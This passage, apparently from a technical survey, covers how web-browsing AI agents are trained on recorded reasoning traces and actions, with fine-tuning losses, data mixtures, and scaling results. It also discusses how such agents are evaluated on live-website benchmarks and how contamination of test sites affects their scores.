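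Cutting the traces short gave worse results than leaving them out. With a 500-character limit, fine-tuning did not improve the student, and with a 250-character limit it made the student worse. The full traces averaged about 1,000 characters, so even the 500-character limit cut many of them off mid-argument, often before they reached a decision. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop partway through its reasoning. A developer who wants shorter traces should therefore have the teacher write briefly rather than cut long ones.

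The reasoning also has to be in the visible text. Lù and Reddy had let Gemini reason only briefly before each action. When they gave it a larger reasoning budget, its traces did not get longer, and a student trained on the new recordings completed only 24.4% of tasks. Gemini was somewhat less successful with the larger budget, but this can't explain much of the drop, because the training set contained only attempts that a judge had accepted and was almost as large as before. Lù and Reddy suspect that Gemini did more thinking privately and wrote down only a summary. The student learns only from the text, so it would miss the steps that led to the decision.

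### Reasoning before pointing

Fan and colleagues also had the model reason about an element's attributes, such as its appearance, before giving its coordinates, which improved pointing accuracy. The exercises they had added for every interactive element on a page, including those the person never touched, helped too. Pointing was most accurate when they used both.

The benefit reversed after further training on long tasks. Models that had learned to reason before pointing scored consistently lower on the planning test than models that had not. The best planner had trained on the extra exercises without the reasoning prompts.

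Fan and colleagues explain that pointing and planning make different demands, and that training reasoning and pointing together may have tied the model too closely to pointing, the simpler task. The model may also have learned to describe elements when a long task requires it to review progress and choose the next step. Both explanations fit OpenCUA's result that screen descriptions can distract an agent.

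### Traces in another model's style

Some recent models learn to reason at length during their original training, before any fine-tuning on web data. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *WEASEL* that fine-tuning such a model on another model's traces can make it worse, which they attribute to a clash of style.

Their remedy keeps the recorded actions but replaces the traces. For each step, the program gives the untrained student the goal, the history, the page and the recorded action, and the student writes a reason for the action in its own style. They tested this on Qwen3-8B, which reads the accessibility tree, using 10,000 steps from AgentTrek, a set of recordings in which a model followed written tutorials.

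| Training steps | Original traces | Student's own traces |
|---|---|---|
| chosen at random | 16.5% | 18.2% |
| chosen by the WEASEL method | 17.0% | 21.2% |

The scores are success rates on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. The untrained model scored 16.4%. Training on the student's own traces added 1.7 and 4.2 points, or about three and seven tasks. Training on the original traces barely raised the score, but did not lower it in this comparison.

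There are clearer signs of damage elsewhere in the study, but shortened pages seem to have caused most of it. When Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all 52,000 AgentTrek steps and shortened each page to the part around the target, its success on the MiniWoB practice tasks fell from 61.1% to 40.3%. With the same recordings and full pages, it fell only to 59.4%. Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to reason at length, nearly doubled its score on WebArena-Lite, from 5.5% to 10.9%, with the same recordings and full pages.

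Other teams have successfully trained reasoning models on a different model's traces. Lù and Reddy's student model learned a great deal from Gemini's traces. Awadallah and colleagues built Fara-1.5 from Qwen3.5, which can answer directly or think at length first. They trained Fara-1.5 to answer directly, with short thoughts from their pipeline. Turning on the model's own thinking at test time used many more tokens and gave little or no gain. They suspect the pipeline's short thoughts are better than the ones Qwen3.5 writes itself.

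These results conflict less than they seem to. Awadallah and colleagues changed how the finished agent worked, while Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues changed the training text. The amount of data also differs. Fara-1.5 trained on well over a million steps, which is probably enough to teach a new style of reasoning, whereas 10,000 steps may only disrupt the existing one. Matching the student's style looks most useful when the training set is small.

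### When past reasoning stays in the input

An agent's traces can also influence its later steps. Yakovleva, Pärssinen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tuning Qwen2.5-VL to Improve Its Web Interaction Skills*, using Qwen2.5-VL-32B on tasks that need only one click. They observed that the model tended to assume its actions had worked instead of checking the screen.

Their browser draws the mouse pointer on each screenshot, and the model can only move the pointer to a position or click. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and then outputs an action. It can move the pointer repeatedly within a step limit, and the task ends when it clicks. The click succeeds if the pointer is inside the target's box.

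The benchmark has 430 saved web pages. Each task has a simple wording, such as clicking the element that displays "English", and a more natural one, such as switching the website's language to English. The model attempted every task five times. Yakovleva and colleagues varied whether the model received its earlier reasoning and actions, and whether the prompt told it to compare the positions of the pointer and the target before acting.

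Each cell in the table gives the figure for the simple wording first and the natural wording second. The figures are accurate to within one or two points.

| Earlier reasoning and actions | Checking instructions | Untrained | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | yes | 92% / 91% | 94% / 94% | – |
| visible | yes | 87% / 87% | 93% / 91% | 94% / 94% |
| visible | no | 87% / 86% | 92% / 91% | 95% / 94% |

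Showing the untrained model its own history lowered its score by four or five points, and the instructions to check the pointer recovered at most one. Hiding the history would solve the problem on these tasks, but an agent needs its history on longer ones.

Yakovleva and colleagues dealt with this through self-distillation, in which the teacher and the student start as copies of the same model but receive different inputs. Training adjusts the student to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

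KL = Σ *p*(teacher) × log [ *p*(teacher) / *p*(student) ]

The sum runs over the possible outputs. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.99 to moving the pointer and 0.01 to clicking. A student that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 0.64, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.07.

Stage 1 teaches the model to choose between moving and clicking. The training screenshots show the pointer at varying distances from the target. The student receives only the screenshot and the task, while the teacher also receives the correct action and the coordinates of the pointer and the target. The student's accuracy on this choice rose from 79% to 94%, close to the teacher's 99%.

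**Stage 2** teaches the model to keep looking at the screen when its history is visible. The teacher is now the stage 1 model, with its history hidden and the instructions to check the pointer included. The student receives the history without those instructions and has to produce the same output, so it learns to ignore the distracting text.

Stage 2 also changed what the model did after a mistake. When its first move missed the target, the untrained model still finished the task in 1.9% of cases, and the stage 1 model never did. Both usually clicked straight after moving. After stage 2, the model corrected 35% of its first misses.

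This habit could explain the whole gain from stage 2 in the row with visible history and checking instructions. The stage 1 model succeeded on 91% of the naturally worded tasks and never corrected a miss, so its first move must have missed on about 9% of them. If the stage 2 model missed as often but corrected 35% of its misses, it would succeed on 91 + 0.35 × 9 ≈ 94% of tasks, as measured.

Yakovleva and colleagues tested only single clicks, and longer tasks could give different results. But Wang and colleagues found something similar with OpenCUA, where keeping full L2 thoughts in the history was no better than keeping one-line L1 descriptions, and may have introduced false statements that distracted the model. Their agent therefore writes a full thought at each step but keeps only the one-line version in the history. As a result, it can lose facts from pages whose screenshots are no longer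 in the input.

### Whether the written reason explains the action

When a model adds a reasoning trace to a human recording, it can't report the person's reasons because it has no access to them. Someone may have opened the third recipe because of its photograph, while the trace gives the cooking time as the reason. In their prompt, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues give the model the action, tell it to assume that the action hasn't happened yet, and ask why it should come next. The model therefore writes a justification for a decision already made.

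Reasoning written after the fact can be good enough for training, because the student needs a reason that leads from the screen to the right action, whether or not anyone had that reason at the time. The Qwen3-8B experiment supports this, since replacement traces written afterwards worked better than the original AgentTrek traces, which came from the model that performed the tasks. The replacements also differed in style, so the experiment doesn't show that writing traces afterwards is better in general.

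A trace can harm training if it depends on information the agent won't have. OpenCUA's generator receives a red marker on the click, and its reflector receives the screenshot taken after it. A trace could therefore describe the result of a click as though it were visible beforehand, and the student would learn to make such claims without evidence. Checking that the trace, screenshot and command agree should catch some of these cases, but a language model does that check too. The second stage in UI-TARS is a stricter test because the model has to reach the action without being given it, though a poor thought that happens to end in the right click can still pass.

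Accuracy matters more when a user reads the agent's thoughts to find out why it did something. The thoughts do affect the action to some extent, since the agent writes them first and changing the traces changes how many tasks it completes. But the stated reason may not be the real one, because an agent that has learned from justifications might choose a button for its position on the page and then write a sensible sentence about its label. Traces written during a task can also be incomplete, as Gemini's probably were when it reasoned at greater length.

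A thought is more reliable as a statement of the agent's next action. If the thought is to open "Review details" but the coordinates fall on "Pay now", a program can detect the conflict before performing the click, whatever caused the mistake.

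## Fine-tuning on the recordings

Once each recorded step has a thought and an action, developers can fine-tune a model on the recordings, usually mixed with other training tasks. Most projects do this similarly, but their agents have scored from 31% to 72% on the live-website benchmark Online-Mind2Web.

### One example per step

The birria taco task in MolmoWeb's data has six steps, so it gives six training examples.

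| Step | Thought, in short | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the Food Network site | open foodnetwork.com |
| 2 | search for the recipe, starting with the search bar | click at (80.5, 8.2) |
| 3 | the search bar is active, so type the name | type "tacos birria" |
| 4 | the text is in place, so press Enter | press Enter |
| 5 | the third recipe takes 2 hours 45 minutes, so open it | click at (21.5, 96.8) |
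| 6 | the recipe fits, so finish | send a closing message |

For the example from step 4, the model receives the instruction, the screenshot with the text already in the search bar, the page's address and title, and the record of steps 1 to 3. It has to reproduce the thought and action of step 4. The input contains nothing from steps 5 and 6, because later steps aren't available when the agent works on a real task.

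Number the trajectories *n* and the steps within each one *t*. The loss over the whole set is

L = −Σₙ Σₜ log π(*r*ₙₜ, *a*ₙₜ | *I*ₙ, *o*ₙₜ, *h*ₙₜ)

where *r* is the thought, *a* the action, *I* the instruction, *o* the screenshot and *h* the history. *JHiMA-WebRL* uses the same double sum in a variant with two models. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) starts from two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One copy learns to split a task into subtasks from the instruction and the first screenshot. The other receives that list as an extra input and learns to predict the next action.

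This loss treats the recorded action as the only correct one. At step 4, clicking the search button would work as well as pressing Enter, but training still moves the model towards Enter. The loss also gives every step the same weight, so long tasks count for more than short ones. Across the task types that Awadallah, Lara and colleagues listed for Fara-7B, shopping lists made up about 1.5% of the training trajectories but, at 51 actions each, about 10% of the steps.

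### The mask in Fara-1.5

Fara-1.5 keeps three screenshots in its input, along with every earlier thought and action. Awadallah and colleagues also make one training example from each step, but the loss covers the last three turns of the example and not just the newest. The example from step 6 of a hotel booking looks like this:

| Turn | Screenshot | Thought and action | Counts towards the loss |
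|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | left out | in the input | no |
| 4 and 5 | in the input | in the input | yes |
| 6 | in the input | for the model to predict | yes |

The loss for this example is

*L*₆ = −Σⱼ *m*ⱼ log π(*r*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ | everything before turn *j*'s thought)

where the mask *m*ⱼ is 1 for turns 4, 5 and 6 and 0 for the others. The mask restricts the loss to actions that respond to a screenshot still in the input. Without it, the model would have to produce the coordinates of a click on a calendar it has no image of, and it could do that only by memorising the answer or guessing where calendars usually appear.

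The mask has two side effects. If every step of a ten-step trajectory becomes an example, steps 1 to 8 each count three times in the loss, step 9 twice and step 10 once, so the final answer gets a third of the weight of an early click. The model also learns some steps from fewer screenshots than the three the finished agent normally has. In the example that ends at step 6, it predicts step 4 from one screenshot and step 5 from two, because it can use only what comes earlier in the sequence.

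MolmoWeb doesn't need such a mask because it has one screenshot in its input and one turn to predict. The rest of its history is text from the last ten steps. Its successor, MolmoWeb 2, released in December 2026, extends this to thirty steps, according to *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum about the model's technical report.

### What goes into the mixture

Gupta and colleagues train MolmoWeb in a single stage that mixes all their data in fixed ratios. Fara-1.5's final mixture has more categories. A dash means a project has no separate share for that kind of example.

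| Kind of example | MolmoWeb | Fara-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web tasks recorded by machine | 57% | 60.0% |
| Tasks on simulated sites | – | 12.8% |
| Filling in forms and talking with the user | – | 12.5% |
| Tasks and segments recorded by people | 23% | – |
| Pointing at elements | 15% | 8.8% |
| Questions about images | 5% | 4.9% |
| Dragging | – | 0.8% |
| Following instructions and refusing harmful requests | – | 0.1% |

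Of the 2.2 million screenshot questions in MolmoWeb's share, 54% ask for text or values on the page, 26% ask what the user can do there, and 20% ask for a summary. Some need a little reasoning, such as working out the total cost of buying a shoe in all four of its colours at $33 each ($132).

The ratios matter because the sources differ greatly in size. MolmoWeb's data has 10.5 million pointing exercises and questions but only 2.2 million trajectory steps. Drawing examples at random from the pool would make exercises and questions 83% of training, and the fixed ratios cut this to 20%. The single Gemini agent's recordings and the short segments cut from human recordings have almost the same number of steps, 793,000 and 781,000, but they make up 35% and 5% of the mixture, so each of the agent's steps counts about seven times as much as a step from the human segments.

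Gupta and colleagues tried several mixtures and kept the one with the best balance of scores across their evaluation benchmarks. This probably makes the published scores slightly optimistic, since they used the same benchmarks to choose the mixture. Awadallah and colleagues also compared mixtures and chose the one with the highest task success among those that didn't make the model worse at pointing and answering questions.

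No ratio can make up for actions that rarely occur in the data, such as hovering and dragging, which MolmoWeb struggles with. Fara-1.5 addresses the lack of dragging by including a small share of dragging exercises in its training data.

Gupta and colleagues train MolmoWeb's language model, vision encoder and adapter together, starting from Molmo2, a general vision-language model trained on image captions and questions about single images. Training runs for up to 50,000 updates of 128 examples each, or 6.4 million examples, on 64 Nvidia H100 processors.

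Fara-1.5's models pass over their data twice, also in batches of 128. The 9-billion-parameter model trained on 32 of Nvidia's newer B200 processors for about four days, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 64 of them for about five. That makes roughly 128 and 320 processor-days. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises over the first tenth of training to 5 × 10⁻⁶. It then falls along a cosine curve,

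rate = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × ½ (1 + cos π*u*)

where *u* goes from 0 to 1 over the rest of training. Halfway down, the rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Small updates suit fine-tuning because the starting model can already read pages and write sensible text, and large ones could destroy these abilities.

Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* describes training the models in two supervised stages, followed by reinforcement learning on live websites. The models have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and start from Qwen3.5, as Fara-1.5 does. The new dataset, MolmoWebMix 2, has about 34,000 trajectories. It covers more websites than the first dataset, and some tasks require the agent to combine information from several sites. Ai2 used GLM-5.3-Flash to retry tasks that the original recording agent had failed. The dataset also includes harmful requests that the agent should refuse.

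### The effect of more recordings

Gupta and colleagues trained MolmoWeb on 1%, 10% and all of an earlier version of their data.

| Benchmark | 1% of the data | 10% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 44.5% | 63.2% | 68.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 11.7% | 20.4% | 21.9% |

These scores are lower than the final model's 78.2% and 35.3%, partly because the agents had 30 steps per task instead of 100. The first tenfold increase added 18.7 points on WebVoyager and 8.7 on Online-Mind2Web, while the second added only 5.3 and 1.5. The 1.5-point gain is about five tasks on Online-Mind2Web, too few to distinguish from chance. Awadallah and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about four points either way on this benchmark, after averaging three runs.

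The experiment with matched tasks fits the same curve. The 2,700 machine recordings number about 2% as many as the earlier dataset's 134,000 trajectories, and the model trained on them scored 53.0% and 16.8%, between the results for 1% and 10%.

The teacher's ability explains only part of the plateau. With 30 steps, the Gemini teacher completed 74.4% of WebVoyager tasks, so a student at 68.5% could gain little more by imitating it. But on Online-Mind2Web the teacher completed 34.8%, almost 13 points more than the student, and more recordings of the same kind were not closing that gap. The student may have been too small, or may have needed other kinds of examples.

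### The effect of a larger model

Awadallah and colleagues trained three sizes of Fara-1.5 on the same data. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and the WebTailBench column counts only tasks that ended in the correct state.

| Parameters | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 80.8% ± 2.3 | 57.3% ± 4.3 | 27.4% ± 2.8 |
| 9 billion | 86.6% ± 2.0 | 63.4% ± 4.3 | 32.3% ± 2.8 |
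| 27 billion | 89.3% ± 1.8 | 72.3% ± 3.8 | 40.2% ± 3.0 |

They conclude that the intervals are small compared with the score gaps between model sizes. This is clearest for the smallest and largest models. The intervals for the 4 and 9 billion parameter models overlap on Online-Mind2Web, but the models rank in the same order on all three benchmarks, so the difference is probably real.

Larger models take fewer steps on average, mainly because they fail less often on hard tasks and failed attempts run long. On tasks that all three sizes completed, the number of steps was nearly the same.

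On this evidence, a developer with plenty of recordings gains more from a larger model than from more recordings of the same kind. Increasing the model from 9 to 27 billion parameters added 8.9 points on Online-Mind2Web, while MolmoWeb's last tenfold increase in data added 1.5.

### Comparing MolmoWeb with MolmoWeb 2

MolmoWeb-8B trained on 278,500 trajectories and scored 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web. MolmoWeb 2 27B, whose new dataset has about 34,000 trajectories, scored 64.8% after supervised training and 75.3% after reinforcement learning. The supervised score was 29.5 points higher with a dataset about one-eighth the size, but almost everything else changed too. The table compares both models with Fara-1.5 and gives each teacher's own score on the benchmark. GLM-5.3-Flash's score comes from Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), an AI-written summary of Ai2's announcement on a French news site.

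| Model | Starting model | Teacher and its score | Recordings | Score after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb-8B | Molmo2 | mainly Gemini 3 Flash, 44.8% | 278,500 trajectories | 35.3% |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | Qwen3.5 | mainly GPT-5.4, 83.4% | 1.57 million steps | 63.4% |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion | Qwen3.5 | mainly GPT-5.4, 83.4% | 1.57 million steps | 72.3% |
| MolmoWeb 2 27B | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.3-Flash for some tasks, 70.7% | about 34,000 trajectories | 64.8% |

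Model size probably accounts for less than a third of the difference. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 is almost as small as MolmoWeb-8B but scores 28 points higher, while going from 9 to 27 billion parameters added 8.9 points.

The teacher seems to matter more. MolmoWeb-8B finished 9.5 points below its teacher, and the largest Fara-1.5 finished 11.1 points below its own. A student copying an agent that completes 44.8% of tasks was unlikely to reach 64.8%. Awadallah and colleagues describe their teacher's score as an approximate upper limit for this kind of training. A student can exceed it because filtering removes the teacher's failures, and the student that Logeswaran and colleagues trained on filtered travel bookings did better than its teacher.

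**The starting model** also differs. Awadallah and colleagues fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on a small amount of data from other domains, mainly so it could work with their software. It completed 73.4% of WebVoyager tasks on four sites, compared with 89.8% for the full Fara-1.5 of the same size. Qwen3.5 evidently needs few recordings to become a fairly good web agent.

The tasks in MolmoWebMix 2 are harder and more varied, so the model probably learns more from each recording. Ai2 presents the dataset as an expansion of the original. If either supervised stage reused older recordings, MolmoWeb 2 trained on more than 34,000 recordings.

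The tests also differed. The model o4-mini judged the MolmoWeb and Fara-1.5 attempts, while Le Fil IA names GPT-6 Luna as the judge for MolmoWeb 2. Gupta and colleagues and Awadallah and colleagues averaged three runs, but the Korean forum post reports a single run for MolmoWeb 2, with verdicts averaged over three judgements. The post also notes that the technical report gives two scores for the finished 27-billion-parameter model, 75.3% in the main results and 63.0% in an appendix. Its author suspects different test settings. If so, settings alone moved the score by 12 points, more than the gap between MolmoWeb 2 27B and the largest Fara-1.5 after supervised training. That gap is therefore weak evidence of which recipe is better.

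The comparison, together with the flat end of MolmoWeb's data curve, suggests that the number of recordings was not what limited MolmoWeb, though it doesn't show that fewer recordings are better.

### How errors build up

The calculation for missed clicks also works for whole steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and can't undo a mistake, it finishes 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of 20-step tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%.

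Real steps are not independent, because one mistake makes an agent trained by imitation more likely to make another. Suppose the agent looking for a taco recipe clicks an advertisement by mistake. The teacher never clicked it, so no training example starts from the page that opens. The agent is more likely to choose badly on a screen unlike those in its training data, and another bad choice can take it even further away. Its history also contains its own mistake, whereas the histories in training came from successful recordings.

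A worst case shows how much this drift can matter. Say the agent has a 5% chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers afterwards. Over 20 steps it takes

Σₜ (1 − 0.95ᵗ) = 7.8

wrong steps on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Filtering the recordings removes many of the examples that could teach a model to recover from mistakes. MolmoWeb's machine recordings include only attempts that a judge accepted, and Fara-1.5's efficiency check also rejects attempts with many loops or unnecessary actions. OpenCUA's pipeline avoids part of this problem by leaving mistakes in the history and training on the correction. MolmoWeb sometimes goes back a page after a mistake, or scrolls up again when it hasn't found something, but it doesn't do so reliably.

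Fara-1.5's results are consistent with errors building up. Success falls steadily as attempts get longer, and failed attempts often run to the 100-step limit. Very short attempts also tend to fail, because the agent answers too early. However, hard tasks need more steps, so some of the decline reflects task difficulty.

MolmoWeb's results are better evidence because Gupta and colleagues tested several attempts at the same tasks. On WebVoyager, MolmoWeb-8B completed 78.2% of tasks in one attempt of up to 100 steps. With three separate attempts of up to 30 steps each, at least one succeeded on 86.2% of tasks. Starting again returns the agent to a familiar page, which seems to help more than letting it continue from where it ended up.

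To estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, they ran five attempts per task and counted the successes, *c*:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(5 − *c*, *k*) / C(5, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two of the five attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of two attempts chosen at random from the five succeeded is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. The table compares MolmoWeb-8B's results on Online-Mind2Web, at 100 steps per attempt, with the results expected if attempts were independent and all tasks were equally hard.

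| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 60.5% | 82.5% |

Repeated attempts raise the score considerably, so many failures are chance slips on tasks the model can do. But the model fails all four attempts on about 40% of tasks, compared with the 17.5% expected if attempts were independent. On those tasks it seems to lack a skill, and retrying won't help. The scores also rely on the benchmark's judge to pick out the successful attempt. An ordinary user would need another way to tell which attempt worked, and could hardly let an agent repeat a task such as placing an order.

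### Picking the next token

MolmoWeb tends to repeat failed clicks under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Gupta and colleagues compared greedy decoding on WebVoyager with two kinds of random sampling that first exclude unlikely tokens.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| greedy | 61.4% |
| random among the 20 most probable tokens | 67.4% |
| random among the most probable tokens that together reach 80% | 68.5% |

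Both random methods used a temperature of 0.7, which means raising each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Their scores are too close to show which cut-off is better.

Greedy decoding does worse because a failed click often leaves the screen unchanged. The next input is then almost the same as the last, so the model's most probable action is likely to be the same click. Suppose that, at the token where the two actions differ, the model gives 70% to repeating the click and 30% to trying another element. Greedy decoding repeats the click every time. At a temperature of 0.7, the probabilities become 77% and 23%, and the 80% cut-off keeps both options. The agent then has a 1 − 0.77⁵ = 73% chance of trying something else within five turns.

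Sampling does not help a more confident model escape the loop. If the model gives the two options probabilities of 85% and 15%, the temperature changes these to 92% and 8%, and the cut-off removes the second option. The agent then stays in the loop until something on the page or in its history changes the probabilities.

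## How performance on unseen websites is tested

Researchers test agents on unseen websites in two main ways. The older method compares each of the agent's steps with a recorded demonstration of the task. The newer one has the agent attempt the task on the live web, and a judge, usually a language model, decides whether the agent completed it.

### Three degrees of novelty

Mind2Web, a dataset of human recordings from Deng and colleagues, divides its test tasks into three groups. The first contains new tasks on websites that appear in the training data. The second contains tasks on new websites whose domain, meaning a subject area such as travel, appears in the training data. The third contains tasks from domains that don't appear there at all. For example, if the training data includes recordings from one airline's site, a task on an airline site that isn't in the training data belongs to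 the second group.

- Cross-task tests use new tasks on sites in the training data, such as changing a seat on the same airline's site.
- Cross-website tests use new sites in a domain that the training data covers, such as another airline.
- Cross-domain tests use domains that are missing from the training data, such as government services.

The names of the three groups describe their distance from Mind2Web's own training set. An agent trained on other recordings may never have seen any of the sites, in which case all three groups test it on new ones. This applies to the BrowserForge agents of Tang and colleagues, who did not train on Mind2Web but report a score for each group.

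The groups also differ in difficulty. Before Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it, Qwen3.5-4B got 39.5% of steps right in the cross-task group, 35.1% in the cross-website group and 40.0% in the cross-domain group. If a fine-tuned model scores four points lower on new sites than on known ones, the new sites may simply be harder. Researchers can check this by testing the model on the same groups before fine-tuning.

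### Comparing steps with a recording

In a recorded test, the model receives the page from one step of a recording, along with the task and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action. Step accuracy over *N* steps is

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σₜ [*a*ₜ = *a*\*ₜ]

where *a*ₜ is the model's action, *a*\*ₜ is the recorded one, and the bracket is again 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The test is cheap and repeatable because the pages never change.

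The main weakness of scoring each step against a recording is that, like the training loss, it treats only the recorded route as correct. Suppose the task is to find women's running shoes under $80, and the person who made the recording began by opening the "Women" menu. An agent that types "women's running shoes" into the search box is marked wrong on that step, although the search would have worked.

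Step accuracy can also overstate an agent's ability. After a mistake, the test continues from the next recorded page, so the agent never faces the results of its wrong click.

The two kinds of test can therefore rank models differently. In the results that Tang and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 44.9% of Mind2Web steps right, compared with 38.2% for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. On the live tasks of Online-Mind2Web, however, the larger model scored 19.7% and the smaller one 25.7%. Chance may explain part of this six-point gap on 300 tasks, but a developer relying on the step scores would have chosen the larger model.

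### Four tests on live websites

| Test | Tasks and sites | Usual judge | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 tasks on 15 well-known sites, including Apple, GitHub and Allrecipes | GPT-4o | the whole task |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 popular sites | WebJudge, running on o4-mini | the whole task |
| WebTailBench v1.5 | less common tasks, such as booking a particular hotel on Orbitz | GPT-5.2 and o4-mini | correct steps, and separately a correct final state |
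| Odysseys | 200 long tasks, usually across several sites | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | the share of requirements met, and separately all of them |

WebVoyager's judge receives the task, the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge adds two stages before the verdict. According to Gupta and colleagues, a model first lists the task's key requirements, then picks out the key screenshots and bases its decision on those alone. A typical Online-Mind2Web task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The benchmark grades tasks as easy, medium or hard by how many steps a person needs to complete them.

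Awadallah and colleagues report two scores on WebTailBench. Process success means passing a step-by-step check like the one that filters their training data. Outcome success also requires the final state to be correct. They revised the benchmark because the original judge penalized agents that stopped at a page asking for the customer's details, even when the only way to continue was to invent them. In version 1.5, stopping there counts as success. They also rewrote 270 tasks that had old dates or unclear wording.

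The choice of score makes a large difference. On WebTailBench version 1.5, Fara-7B has 48.8% process success and 24.1% outcome success. It scored 38.4% on the original WebTailBench.

For *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), 248 people in the US and UK labelled 2,380 stretches of their own browsing history, of which 696 passed quality checks. GPT-5.4 combined related stretches into longer tasks, and the researchers added other tasks that they or GPT-5.4 had written. One easy task is to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, and find a video on installing a dishwasher part. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums.

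Each task has about six requirements, and the judge checks them one at a time. An agent that meets five out of six gets 83% on the averaged score but zero on the perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.9% and got a perfect score on 44.5% of tasks, including 97.8% of easy tasks but only 11.0% of hard ones.

### Where the best systems stand

The table shows leading published scores for a commercial model and an open model on each test. The GPT-5.4 and Fara-1.5 results come from Awadallah and colleagues, the Claude result from Jang and colleagues, and the MolmoWeb 2 results from Ai2.

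| Test | Commercial model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.4, 93.4% | Fara-1.5 27B, 89.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4, 83.4% | MolmoWeb 2 27B, 75.3% |
| WebTailBench v1.5, final state correct | GPT-5.4, 57.4% | Fara-1.5 27B, 40.2% |
| Odysseys, all requirements met | Claude Opus 4.6, 44.5% | MolmoWeb 2 27B, 46.0% |

MolmoWeb 2's lead on Odysseys amounts to three tasks out of 200.

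Some companies report higher scores on Online-Mind2Web. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published results last updated in April 2026, shows Browser Use Cloud at 97.0% and GPT-5.4 at 93.0%. The company behind Browser Use Cloud scored it with its own judge, and OpenAI did not release the runs behind its GPT-5.4 score.

The newest commercial models would probably do better than the ones in the table. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, passed 86.7% of the test tasks in *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of 153 offline copies of real websites. GPT-5.5, released in April, passed 26.9% through the same screenshot interface.

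### Training sites among the test sites

A high score on popular sites is evidence of generalisation only if those sites were new to the agent. Many were not new to MolmoWeb, because some of its training tasks imitate those in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Gupta and colleagues also wrote task templates by hand, mainly for WebVoyager's sites. For Online-Mind2Web, they sometimes moved the imitated task to another site in the same category, which is closer to a cross-website test.

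The other two benchmarks, DeepShop and WebTailBench, were not imitated in this way, which allows a rough check on whether familiar tasks gave the model an advantage. MolmoWeb-8B trailed its Gemini teacher by 7.4 points on WebVoyager and 9.5 on Online-Mind2Web, the two imitated benchmarks, and by 13.0 on DeepShop and 14.0 on WebTailBench. These gaps are consistent with such an advantage. However, as a share of the teacher's score, the student did about equally well on Online-Mind2Web (79%), DeepShop (76%) and WebTailBench (78%), and clearly better only on WebVoyager (91%).

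Fara-1.5 was probably also trained on some of the test sites. Awadallah and colleagues sample live sites from a list of hundreds and favour popular ones, and the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web benchmarks also use popular sites. They describe how they choose sites but don't mention removing those used in the benchmarks.

One experiment suggests how much familiarity with the test websites can help a model. Researchers built working copies of four WebVoyager sites and trained Qwen3.5-9B on tasks in the copies. The model then completed 83.4% of tasks on the four live sites, compared with 73.4% for a version trained only on other sites. The first model also had more training data, so familiarity may explain only part of the gain.

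Before collecting any recordings for BrowserForge, Tang and colleagues removed web addresses that overlap with the benchmarks. They don't specify whether this excludes whole sites or only the matching pages. If it excludes only the pages, the agent could still have trained on other pages of a test site.

*WebHarbor* separates training sites from test sites most clearly, but only for one of the benchmarks. Its developers kept the copies of all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training, so live WebVoyager tests their agent on new sites. They also copied all 136 Online-Mind2Web sites but held out only 30 copies in total, so the agent trained on copies of at least 106 of those sites. They excluded the benchmark's own tasks from training, which makes Online-Mind2Web mostly a cross-task test for this agent, with new tasks on familiar sites.

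None of these precautions covers pretraining, when a general vision-language model has very likely seen text about GitHub or Apple, and probably images of their pages. It may have learned where the search box is or how the site names its categories. Tests on famous sites can't separate this knowledge from a general skill at reading unfamiliar pages.

### One model, many scores

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. *Online Mind2Web*, a results page at Princeton University, lists two scores for GPT-5 that are ten points apart. Its maintainers reproduced both, using different scaffolds (also called harnesses), the programs that pass pages to a model and carry out its actions. Other researchers report three more scores for GPT-5.

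| How GPT-5 operated the browser | Source | Online-Mind2Web score |
|---|---|---|
| numbered labels on screenshots, up to 100 steps | Awadallah and colleagues | 57.7% |
| the SeeAct scaffold | *Online Mind2Web* | 42.3% |
| the accessibility tree, up to 30 steps | Gupta and colleagues | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 planned, and a smaller model found the elements | Tang and colleagues | 33.3% |
| another scaffold | *Online Mind2Web* | 32.0% |

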